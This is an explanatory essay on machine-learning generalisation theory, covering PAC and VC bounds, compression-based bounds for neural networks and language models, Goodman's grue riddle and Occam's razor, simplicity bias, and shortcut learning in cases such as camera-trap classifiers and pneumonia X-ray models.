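The proof requires a rule with no training errors. If every rule in the class makes errors, one can still bound the gap between training error and risk, but keeping it within one percentage point then takes about 92,000 examples instead of 1,850. The theorem also doesn't show how to find a rule that fits. Michael Kearns and Valiant showed that for some natural classes, a fast way of finding such a rule would also break widely used encryption systems such as RSA.

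Many classes are infinite because their rules contain adjustable numbers, such as the rules of the form "the parcel arrives today if its weight is between a and b". For these classes ln |H| is useless, and the guarantee depends instead on how many different patterns of answers the rules can produce on a given set of inputs. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, it contains a rule that gives those labels. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. The weight rules can label two parcels of different weights in all four ways. With three parcels of different weights, no range includes the lightest and the heaviest but leaves out the one in between, so the VC dimension is 2.

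Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved a version of Valiant's theorem for infinite classes. For a class of VC dimension d, it is enough to have

m = (K · d/ε) · ln(1/(δε))

examples, where K is a fixed constant. The requirement grows in proportion to d, however many rules there are. If d is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every distribution. As *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* explains, a finite VC dimension is exactly what a class needs if a learner is to have a guarantee that holds for any distribution.

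### Networks that can memorise

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published an experiment that seemed to show that such guarantees did not cover large neural networks. They replaced the correct labels of training images with random ones, using image sets that included CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. The networks could still fit the random labels. Yet networks of the same kind did well on new images after training on the correct labels.

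A class of models that can fit 50,000 random labels must have an enormous capacity, which pushes the bound on its error above 100%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. Better constants could not lower it below 90%. With random labels in ten categories, the training error is zero, but the error on new photographs is 90% because no model can do better than guessing. A valid bound that depends only on the class, the number of examples and the training error has the same value for correct labels that are also fit perfectly, so it must be at least 90% for them too.

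One way out is to treat the rules in a class unequally. Before seeing any data, someone gives each rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. In the proof, each rule then gets its own share P(h) · δ of the permitted failure probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class satisfies

risk ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains how to apply this to a trained network. If rules with shorter descriptions get more weight, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C for a network that compresses to a file of C bits. This term depends on the compressed file size of the trained network, not on the size of the class.

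The compression has to be severe, however. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the guaranteed limit on error is the training error plus 8.4 percentage points for a file of 1,000 bits, or plus 83 points for a file of 100,000 bits. Before compression, a million 32-bit parameters take up 32 million bits.

This bound distinguishes correct labels from random ones. Anyone who has the photographs and a network that reproduces 50,000 random labels can recover those labels, so the network's file must almost certainly hold about 166,000 bits or more. The added term is then over 100 percentage points. With correct labels, a much smaller file may be enough. Zhang and colleagues had proposed that a good measure of generalisation must differ between the two cases. Wilson argues that these bounds meet that requirement and that VC dimension does not.

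PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one rule to a probability distribution Q over rules. The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, which measures how far training has moved the weights. If many nearby parameter settings predict equally well, Q can spread across them rather than specify one exactly, and the penalty is smaller.

For example, Wilson cites a 2022 bound by Lotfi and colleagues, under which a network with millions of parameters has, with at least 95% probability, an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. That is far below the 90% error rate of guessing, but still several times the error rate of good networks on the test photographs.

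Wilson concludes that deep learning never required a new theory of generalisation, because large networks combine flexibility with a preference for compressible rules. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* is more sceptical, calling it unclear whether such bounds explain practical networks and noting that a preference among rules guarantees nothing unless it suits the problem. Under the bound, if training finds a rule that fits and compresses well, the rule will probably work on new cases from the same source. The bound does not explain why real photographs allow such a rule, and Wilson's argument relies on the observation that real data tend to be compressible.

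### Bounds for language models

Text breaks the i.i.d. assumption because each token (a word or part of a word) depends on the ones before it. One can treat whole documents as the independent cases, but language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that obtaining a non-vacuous generalization bound at the document level required compressing a model more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded its performance.

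They therefore work token by token. They keep the contexts in the training text fixed and ask how well the model would predict if the next token in each context were a fresh draw from the distribution of natural text. Each token now counts as a case, and the models they consider have around 20 training tokens per parameter. Their illustrative calculation assumes a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and three bits per parameter. The expected loss is then at most about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss of about 2. (A nat is the unit of logarithmic loss when the logarithm is natural.) Random guessing would give a loss of about 11.

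The bound is therefore informative but loose. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to giving the actual next token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 3.8 nats to about 2%. Finzi and colleagues also evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and found that it improved with model size. But the bound applies only to a modified model, with rounded parameters and slightly smoothed predictions, and only to contexts from the training text. They acknowledge that nobody fully understands the step from those contexts to whole new sequences.

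Bounds can be much tighter for fine-tuning, because they can take the original model as given and count only the bits needed to describe the change. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study training in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. They first train a model in the ordinary way, then train a second one with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it. The second model's change from the original is on average 14,796 times more compressible than the first's, and the second model keeps 84–97% of the first's accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. The original model can be taken as given only if its developers did not train it on the sampled problems, since the weights P(h)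 must be independent of the sample.

These bounds usually hold for a specially compressed model, not for the one people use. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, extend them to the model in use by measuring how often it disagrees with the compressed one. The model in use can be wrong only where the compressed model is wrong or where the two disagree. If the compressed model's error is at most 8% and the two disagree on at most 3% of cases, the error of the model in use is at most 11%. Measuring disagreement requires new inputs from the same distribution, but they don't need labels.

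A labelled test set is a better way to measure how well a finished model works. The model is a single fixed rule during testing, so its size and training history don't affect the guarantee. With 10,000 test cases and 95% confidence, its risk is at most 1.2 percentage points above its test error. If an engineer uses the same test set to pick the best of 1,000 finished models, the margin rises to 2.2 points, because picking the best model, like training, chooses a rule to fit the data. Bounds based on compression are looser, but they help explain why training works.

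### Cases from elsewhere

All these results define risk over the same distribution that supplied the examples. Aaronson considers this the most serious drawback of Valiant's theory. He writes that the theory describes a student who prepares for an exam with last year's problems, but not an Einstein who makes predictions about phenomena unlike any observed before.

Risk is also an average, so a failure rate of 0.3% could mean failure in every case of a type that makes up 0.3% of the source. The bound would still hold for that source, but it would be no use to someone who mostly encounters cases of that type.

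Martin and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Karl Popper in which people look at swans only in Raleigh, North Carolina. One hypothesis is that all swans are white. Another is that swans are white in Raleigh and black everywhere else. If 1,000 randomly chosen swans in Raleigh are white, the 3/n bound limits the share of other colours there to 0.3%. Both hypotheses predict that all 1,000 would be white, so the sample doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities.

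Observing more swans in Raleigh won't change that. Zhu and colleagues give a bound for a different distribution, but it requires a labelled sample from that distribution. Because the model doesn't depend on the new sample, the compression penalty disappears and the bound becomes an ordinary test on the new cases. The examples from the old source add nothing to this guarantee.

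## Choosing among rules that fit the same data

More swans from Raleigh don't help us choose between the two hypotheses about swans elsewhere, and more photographs with a red top-left pixel don't help us choose between the two rules for telling cats from dogs. One rule classifies by the animal alone, and the other gives the same answers when the pixel is red and the opposite answers when it is not. Both have the same risk on a source that only produces red pixels, so any guarantee about risk on that source holds for both or for neither. We need a different reason to prefer one rule, and most people would say that the one they prefer is simpler.

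### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman raised a difficulty for this answer in 1946. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues use, "grue" means green until January 1, 2030, and blue thereafter. Everything people have observed about emeralds fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", because all the observations took place before 2030. But the two rules predict different colours for emeralds in 2031.

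Goodman argued that "grue" seems contrived, with a pointless date in its definition, only because we start with the words "green" and "blue". People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue until January 1, 2030, and bleen thereafter", so "green" would seem contrived to them for the same reason.

The pixel example has the same symmetry. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The expression x ⊕ y (read "x XOR y") is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1. The intended rule is x, and its rival is x ⊕ y. Suppose the basic quantities inside a learning system are y and u, where u = x ⊕ y. The rival rule is then u, and the intended rule is u ⊕ y, because applying XOR with y twice restores the original value. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that a learner built this way would choose the rival after seeing only red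 pixels. Success in new conditions can therefore depend on which rules the learner treats as its defaults, even when the training data, the test data and the hypothesis class are fixed.

Goodman's solution was to prefer "green" to "grue" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. This describes how people choose, but by the same standard, a community that had long predicted in terms of "grue" would be right to expect blue emeralds in 2031.

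Davor Lauc (2020) argues in *Machine Learning and the Philosophical Problems of Induction* that the no-free-lunch theorems are a formalisation of Goodman's riddle. The comparison has merit, since both involve rules that agree on the data but give different predictions for the next case. Goodman's reply adds that an appeal to simplicity already presupposes a vocabulary, a point missing from arguments that only count rules.

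### Two small classes that disagree

The size of a hypothesis class can't decide between rules that fit the same data, even though learning theory gives better guarantees for smaller classes. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* shows why with an example that has 19 inputs, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 19. The three observations (4 with 4, 8 with 8 and 11 with 11) fit both the rule x and the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), but for the input 0 the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 9.

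Suppose the learner decides to consider only polynomials up to the third degree. There are 19⁴ = 130,321 of these, and 19 of them fit the observations, namely

x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

for c = 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 18. At x = 0 the product of the three brackets is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9. The 19 rules therefore predict 0, 9, 18, 8 and so on, and every possible answer comes up exactly once. The learner has ruled out almost every conceivable rule and still knows nothing about the outcome for 0.

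The straight lines, a₁x + a₀, form a much smaller class, with 19² = 361 rules. Any two observations determine the line, so the third tests it, and an arbitrary outcome would fit the line only one time in 19. The line through the first two observations is x, and the third observation fits it.

But Ebtekar and colleagues construct another class of 361 rules, x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. The first two observations again determine the rule, x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, which is the rival rule multiplied out. For the input 11 it gives 1,331 − 484 − 66 + 9 = 790, or 41 × 19 + 11, so it passes the same test. The two classes are equally small and each contains exactly one rule that fits, but those two rules give different outputs for the input 0. Any bound that depends only on the number of rules and the fit is the same for both.

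The first two terms of the second class come from a rule that was built around the data, so choosing that class can seem unfair. The guarantees do require people to choose the class before they see the data, but this rules out only those who picked the second class afterwards, not someone who favoured it all along. Ebtekar and colleagues ask why the second class feels tailored to the data and the first doesn't, and point out that without our intuitive preference the situation is symmetric. If the true rule is x, the straight lines do well and the second class does badly, and if the true rule is the cubic, the reverse is true. A low polynomial degree isn't a safe guide in general either, because some rules that are easy to state, such as "round down to a multiple of ten", are fitted very poorly by low-degree polynomials.

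### Simplicity as a means to a guarantee

In *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Tom Sterkenburg defends a form of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simplicity, without claiming that simple rules are more likely to be true. He argues that simplicity is a means to a learning guarantee that holds for any distribution. Such a guarantee requires a class of rules with finite VC dimension, and it gets stronger as the dimension gets smaller. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has a reason to express their assumptions as a small class, as far as those assumptions allow.

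Without that last condition, the advice would be to choose a class with only one rule, which would leave nothing to learn. What people know about the subject favors a larger class, because a smaller one is more likely to leave out every good rule.

In this argument, simplicity is a property of the class of rules, not of the individual rules. Judea Pearl noticed in 1978 that replacing a set of simple rules with an arbitrary set of the same size would give identical results. Daniel Herrmann later described an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which uses small classes of complicated rules and has the same kind of guarantee. Conversely, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, but they can match any labelling of any number of suitably placed points, so their VC dimension is infinite.

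Advice to keep the class small is also of little use to someone training a large neural network, whose class is enormous. Sterkenburg's follow-up paper, which has the same main title and the subtitle *Regularization*, therefore considers structural risk minimisation. In this method the learner arranges a large class as a series of smaller ones and picks the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty. For a class of VC dimension d with weight w, the penalty is proportional to

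√((d + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of examples and δ, as before, the permitted probability of failure. The user fixes the weights in advance.

Sterkenburg considers 100 nested classes with dimensions from 1 to 100, equal weights and δ = 0.05. Picking the best-fitting rule from the whole collection without a penalty gives an error term proportional to √(103/m). With the penalty, √(103/m) becomes √(32.6/m) if the best rule is in the 25th class, which is 44% smaller. If the best rule appears only in the last class, it becomes √(107.6/m), which is about 2% larger. The penalty is therefore a bet that can reduce the error term a lot and increase it only slightly, so it can be sensible even for someone who doubts that the truth is simple. (Peter Grünwald calls this reasoning "luckiness".) If the bet fails, the learner will probably notice, because the selected rule will either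 fit poorly or come from a class late in the series.

Critics suspect that this reasoning is circular. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues showed in 2022 that the bounds favour a complexity penalty if the truth lies in the simple class and favour no penalty if it lies in the complex one. John Norton regards talk of simplicity as a stand-in for facts about the subject matter. The luckiness argument seems a good answer to the charge of circularity, because one can bet on the early classes without believing that they contain the truth.

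This argument doesn't help with grue. The user decides how to divide the rules into classes, and the argument applies equally to someone who puts grue-like rules in the early classes. Sterkenburg acknowledges that the theory can't justify one division over another. He also restricts the argument to a stable distribution, and makes no claim about less well understood techniques such as stopping the training of a network early. When the distribution is stable, the rule that goes by the animal and the rule that swaps its answers have exactly the same risk, so the argument gives no reason to prefer either.

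### Short programs

Ranking individual rules requires a measure of each rule's simplicity. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and Leonid Levin improved, measures simplicity by the length of computer programs. In this scheme, a universal computer, which can run any program, receives random bits as its program. The chance that the bits begin with a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The prior probability of a sequence of data is the probability that the computer's output begins with that sequence. To make a prediction, the ideal learner discards every program that contradicts the data so far and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

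Suppose it takes 20 extra bits to write the date into a program for "grue". Then "grue" starts with about a millionth of the weight of "green". The two make the same predictions until 2030, so no observation before then changes that ratio.

The method has the same type of guarantee as weighted forecasters. On a data sequence of any length, its total logarithmic loss is at most ℓ bits more than that of any predictor given by an ℓ-bit program. No computer can carry out the method, though, because no program can determine in general whether another program will ever produce its next output.

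Goodman's problem arises again in the choice of programming language. Any universal language can run programs written in another through an interpreter, so changing languages lengthens the shortest program by at most the interpreter's length. A 1,000-bit difference hardly matters over ten million predictions, but it is more than enough to reverse a 20-bit advantage. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" built in, the program for "green" would be longer than the one for "grue". Ebtekar and colleagues report a 2015 finding by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter that a suitable choice of language can produce any distribution of weights over sequences of a given length. They add that any set of weights can be read as a preference for short descriptions in some code. The word "simplicity" could then describe any preference among rules.

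Rathmanner and Hutter nevertheless advocate Solomonoff induction as a gold standard, and several philosophers have disputed this. Sterkenburg argued in *Solomonoff prediction and Occam's razor* (2016) that the method's distinctive assumption is really that the data come from a source within the reach of computation, and that this is an inductive assumption like any other. Two standard defences are that predictors based on different languages converge as data accumulate, and that computers can at least approximate the method. Sven Neth argued in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) that a defender cannot rely on both, because the computable approximations do not always converge.

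Ebtekar and colleagues respond to the language problem by replacing absolute simplicity with a measure of how accessible a rule is to a particular predictor, given all the information the predictor already has, which they call its information vantage point. One can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing it out in full, by sending a compressed file, or, if the reader has a copy, by writing "Text of Hamlet". Formally, the universal computer gets a second input q, which contains everything already known, including every known programming language. A program then counts as short if it can look up what it needs in q.

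They prove that for any rival predictor with code p and any data x,

loss of the ideal predictor − loss of p ≤ I(p : x), given q

apart from a constant that depends only on the computer. The term on the right is the algorithmic mutual information. It measures by how many bits access to the rival's code would shorten the description of the data, beyond what q already allows. A rival can thus do much better only if its code already contains information about the data that the ideal predictor lacked. According to a companion result, no short program can create such information.

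This does explain why the second class of 361 rules feels tailored. Ebtekar and colleagues note that it is easy to write a program that settles on "the outcome equals the input" after the first observation. A program can single out the cubic before all three observations are in only if someone builds equivalent information into it. The difference is real, but it depends on what we know and would disappear for someone whose records were full of that cubic.

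Likewise, a community whose records all describe emeralds in terms of "grue" gets an equally good guarantee and predicts that emeralds will be blue. Whichever community is wrong will then lose about 20 bits and adapt. That total is small, but all of it could come from one false prediction made with 99.9999% confidence. The guarantee is therefore least useful to someone who has to be right the first time conditions change.

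### Few features

Sparsity is a narrower measure that doesn't involve programming languages. Aaronson and colleagues call a rule sparse if it depends on few of the input features, and they propose that learners should prefer sparse rules. In their model of Goodman's riddle, the input consists of the time t and a number e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The rule has to output 1 for green and 0 for blue. The rule "emeralds are green and sapphires are blue" outputs e. The rival rule outputs e before 2030 and 1 − e afterwards, so it is less sparse because it depends on t as well as e. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a theorem about when sparse rules carry over to new conditions, which a later section covers.

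The choice of rule therefore depends on the list of features. If we replace e with a feature that equals e before 2030 and 1 − e afterwards, the rival becomes the one-feature rule. Aaronson and colleagues answer that we always perceive the world through distinguished features, such as the channels of sight and hearing. This is a reasonable answer for emeralds, because no sense organ detects "grue". It helps less with photographs, because a camera records only pixels. A rule that recognises cats may depend on thousands of pixels. A rule that also swaps its answers according to the colour of a corner pixel depends on at most one more, and on no more if the first rule already used that pixel. Sparsity clearly favours the intended rule only if "cat" is itself a feature, and in that case something must already have picked out "cat" rather than "cat XOR pixel colour".

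Aaronson and colleagues discuss a related weakness. The first layer of a network often mixes all its inputs into weighted sums, so a rule that depended on one input may now depend on many of these sums. They therefore extend the idea to subspace juntas, rules that depend on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. Rotating the axes then no longer changes the measure.

This solves the problem of arbitrary axes, but it weakens the answer to Goodman. Let t be the number of years since the start of 2000, let e be 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire, and let s = t + 100e. Under the rule "green if s is at least 30 and below 130, otherwise blue", an emerald is green at the start of 2026, when s = 126, and blue at the start of 2035, when s = 135. A sapphire has s = 26 and s = 35 on those dates, so it changes from blue to green. This is the grue rule for the whole century, and it depends on just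 one weighted sum, as the green rule does. Critics could object that the rule has two cut-offs where one would do, or that years and gem type should not be added together. Both objections seem fair, but they appeal to further ideas of what is simple or natural.

### What networks prefer

Whatever the justification, training ends with some rule, so one can at least investigate which rules neural networks tend to learn. People often explain their success by citing theorems that show networks can approximate practically any function. Ebtekar and colleagues call this explanation misleading, because even histograms can do that.

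Part of the preference may exist before training begins. Many parameter settings produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues that in wide networks, a disproportionately large part of the parameter space produces functions that much narrower networks can also compute. Drawing parameters at random until the network fits the data is therefore likely to find one of those functions. This agrees with experiments in which networks found by random search, without step-by-step training, did well on new cases.

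Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied rules that assign yes or no to every combination of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2⁷ = 128 combinations and so 2¹²⁸ possible rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They took a rule's prior, its weight before any data, to be the probability that a network with random parameters computes it. Simple rules, meaning those whose table of 128 answers compresses well, tended to have higher priors. The number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, while each rule's prior roughly halves, so the bias is just strong enough to offset the greater number of complex rules.

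The researchers also weakened the bias by increasing the spread of the random starting parameters until the networks entered a regime physicists call chaotic. These networks still fit the training examples but did worse on the remaining inputs when the true rule was simple. By combining the prior with how well each rule fit the data, the researchers accurately predicted which rules ordinary training would find. Mingard and colleagues conclude that deep learning succeeds because the bias matches the structure of the data.

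This is good evidence that small networks of this kind have a preference that did not come from the data, and that this preference affects performance on new inputs. It is not evidence that the preferred rule is right. A bias towards simple rules does not help when the true rule is complex, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorems. "Simple" here also means simple in terms of the inputs the network receives, which leaves open the question of who chose those inputs. In practice, a rule based on a wrong cue may well be simpler than one based on the right cue.

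### Models that tie on the test set

Training on the same data also does not always lead a network to a single "simplest" rule, because random numbers set the starting parameters and the order of the examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) studied the consequences in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which are cases from the training source that developers kept back for testing.

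Two versions of an epidemic model with only two parameters can fit the same early data but predict different peaks. The parameters are β, the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. With β = 0.3 and D = 5 this is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and with β = 0.2 and D = 10 it is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Cases double about every seven days in both versions, so a forecaster can't tell them apart from early case counts. Testing them on held-out days from the first few weeks doesn't help, because both predict those days very well. But in the standard equations, the first epidemic peaks with 6% of the population infected at once and the second with 15%.

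D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in working systems. They trained a model repeatedly, changing only the random numbers, and compared the resulting models on ordinary test cases and on stress tests, which are cases altered or selected to probe a particular weakness. Image classifiers that were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs varied far more in accuracy on pixelated ones. Models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on those from familiar cameras. They found similar problems in language processing and in predictions from patients' health records.

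All of these models get the same test score, but how a user's model behaves in new conditions depends on which one the random numbers happened to produce. The engineer's record of 980 correct photographs out of 1,000 is a good reason to expect about the same score on more photographs from that source, but it doesn't show which of the tied models she has. She can narrow the choice with a stress test for the change she expects, or by adding a requirement to the training, such as that the answer must not change when the image is pixelated. Either step relies on an assumption about which differences between photographs should matter, and that assumption has to come from what she knows about the task.

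## Pairings that held in training and failed elsewhere

When several rules fit the training data equally well, a model sometimes learns one that works only under the conditions the data came from. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use the shape's position as a shortcut, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing once the shapes could appear in the other corners.

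### How training settles on a shortcut

Suppose engineers train a very small model to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. The model receives two numbers for each photograph. The animal signal is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The background signal is +3 for grass and −3 for sand. It is larger because the background fills most of the picture and its colour is easy to pick up. The model computes

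score = a × animal + b × background

and gives "cow" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Both weights, a and b, start at zero, so at first every photograph gets 50%.

With logarithmic loss, each photograph shifts a weight in proportion to both the size of the signal and the probability the model gave to the wrong animal. In the first round, that probability is 0.5 for every photograph. With a step size of 1, the weight a therefore rises by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the weight b by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. After this round, the model gives the following answers.

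| Photograph | Score | Probability of "cow" |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 | 99.3% |
| Cow on a plain grey background | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 62% |
| Cow on sand | 0.5 − 4.5 = −4 | 1.8% |

The same happens with camels, so accuracy is 100% on photographs like those in the training set and 0% when the backgrounds are swapped. The model did learn something about the animals, since it also correctly classifies every photograph with a plain background, but it gives more weight to the background when there is one.

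More training on the same photographs won't fix this. The model now gives the wrong animal a probability of only 0.7%, so the next round adds about 0.007 to a, compared with 0.5 in the first round. Each round adds three times as much to b as to a, so the background's contribution to the score stays nine times as large as the animal's.

A few exceptions in the training set can correct the model's reliance on the background if training continues long enough. Suppose 5% of the photographs show an animal on the other background. The first round then gives a = 0.5 and b = 1.35, and the model gets 95% of the training photographs right. After that, most of the pressure to increase a comes from the exceptions, and the next round adds only about 0.06. It takes 22 more rounds before the animal outweighs the background and the model gets the exceptions right too. If training stops at 95%, the model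 will be right only 5% of the time in a place where 95% of the animals stand on the other background. If training continues until the model gets the exceptions right, it will be right in both places.

Researchers describe the same tendency in large networks, which have far more than two features available. Geirhos and colleagues write that the usual loss for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) likewise reports that networks tend to learn easier features when these are enough to classify correctly. (Which features are easy depends partly on the simplicity bias discussed in the previous section.) Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally good signal also predicts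 it.

Collecting more data of the same kind rarely helps, according to Geirhos and colleagues, because large datasets have systematic biases too.

### Animals at new camera sites

Camera traps are a good way to study this outside the laboratory because they stay in one place and photograph whatever triggers them, so the background hardly changes between pictures. For *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona randomly chose 20 camera sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on 13,553 photographs from ten of the sites, then tested it on photographs taken at those sites on other days and at nine sites not used in training. The species were the same, in roughly the same proportions. The classifier misidentified 19% of the test photographs from the training sites and 41% of those from the new sites.

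It is less clear how much of this the background caused. When the researchers cropped the photographs to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones, and the gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11. That suggests the background was part of the problem. But the error rate still more than doubled at new sites, and cropped photographs from different sites also differ in lighting and camera angle and usually include a little of the scenery.

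*Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) attributes the sometimes catastrophic drops in accuracy in new regions both to different backgrounds and to species missing from the training data. A classifier can't identify a species it has no label for, whichever features it relies on, so failures on those species aren't evidence of a shortcut.

Much larger training sets have not solved the problem. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) cites a 2020 study of a network trained on more than three million camera-trap images from 18 studies across the United States. The network was about 97% accurate within its training domain, but its accuracy dropped to as low as 36% on other datasets from the same region. The article, an opinion piece based on published cases, concludes that most measures of how well a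 model transfers are severely misleading outside narrow uses.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

The evidence about causes is better for a medical case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

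A network trained on X-rays from two hospitals, NIH and Mount Sinai, had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The rate of pneumonia was 34% at Mount Sinai and about 1% at NIH. As a result, 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A rule that ranks patients only by hospital has an AUC of 0.861 on the held-out X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai.

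The pneumonia network could easily have used the same information. Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. When the researchers tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as for networks trained at one hospital. Nearly all its apparent advantage came from comparing patients across hospitals.

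To check this explanation, they built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
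| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better on familiar hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The evidence that they became worse at reading Indiana's X-rays is weaker, because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

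The hospital is informative in the combined data, so a rule that uses it has a lower risk there than one that uses only the lungs. A network that uses the hospital in this way therefore hasn't made a mistake by the standard of its training. The guarantees for new cases from the same source apply to both rules, and they favour the one with the shortcut.

A model can fail even when it relies on a pairing that holds at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube. It might then do well in tests at many hospitals but miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and don't have a tube yet.

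Performance can also drop at the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a network for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on its original set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, with dates running almost a year later. We can't tell from the drop alone whether a shortcut was responsible.

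### Texture and shape

Besides relying on backgrounds, networks can rely too heavily on one property of the object itself. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the fur in a picture of a cat with elephant skin, and standard networks classified the result as an elephant. In ordinary photographs, texture and shape nearly always go together, so a network that learns the texture does well without learning much about the shape.

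This weakness has persisted through several generations of networks. *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* (Baker and Elder, 2022) used animal silhouettes to show that networks, unlike people, are insensitive to how the parts of an object fit together. In 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks in the journal *iScience*. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, turning some into black silhouettes and removing the outline from others while keeping the texture. Whenever recognition depended on overall shape alone, the networks did worse than people. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognised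 them easily, but most networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail". Biyu He told reporters that no model fully reproduced the human pattern, according to EFE's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos*.

Networks trained on both images and text came closer to human performance overall, but they lost that advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or had to be judged by itself. Training therefore affects how much a network relies on texture. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) report in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* that networks trained on sequences of views of a scene, along with information about the camera's movement, matched human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape. Although this task differs from naming a silhouette, the result is evidence against the idea that neural networks can't learn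 shape.

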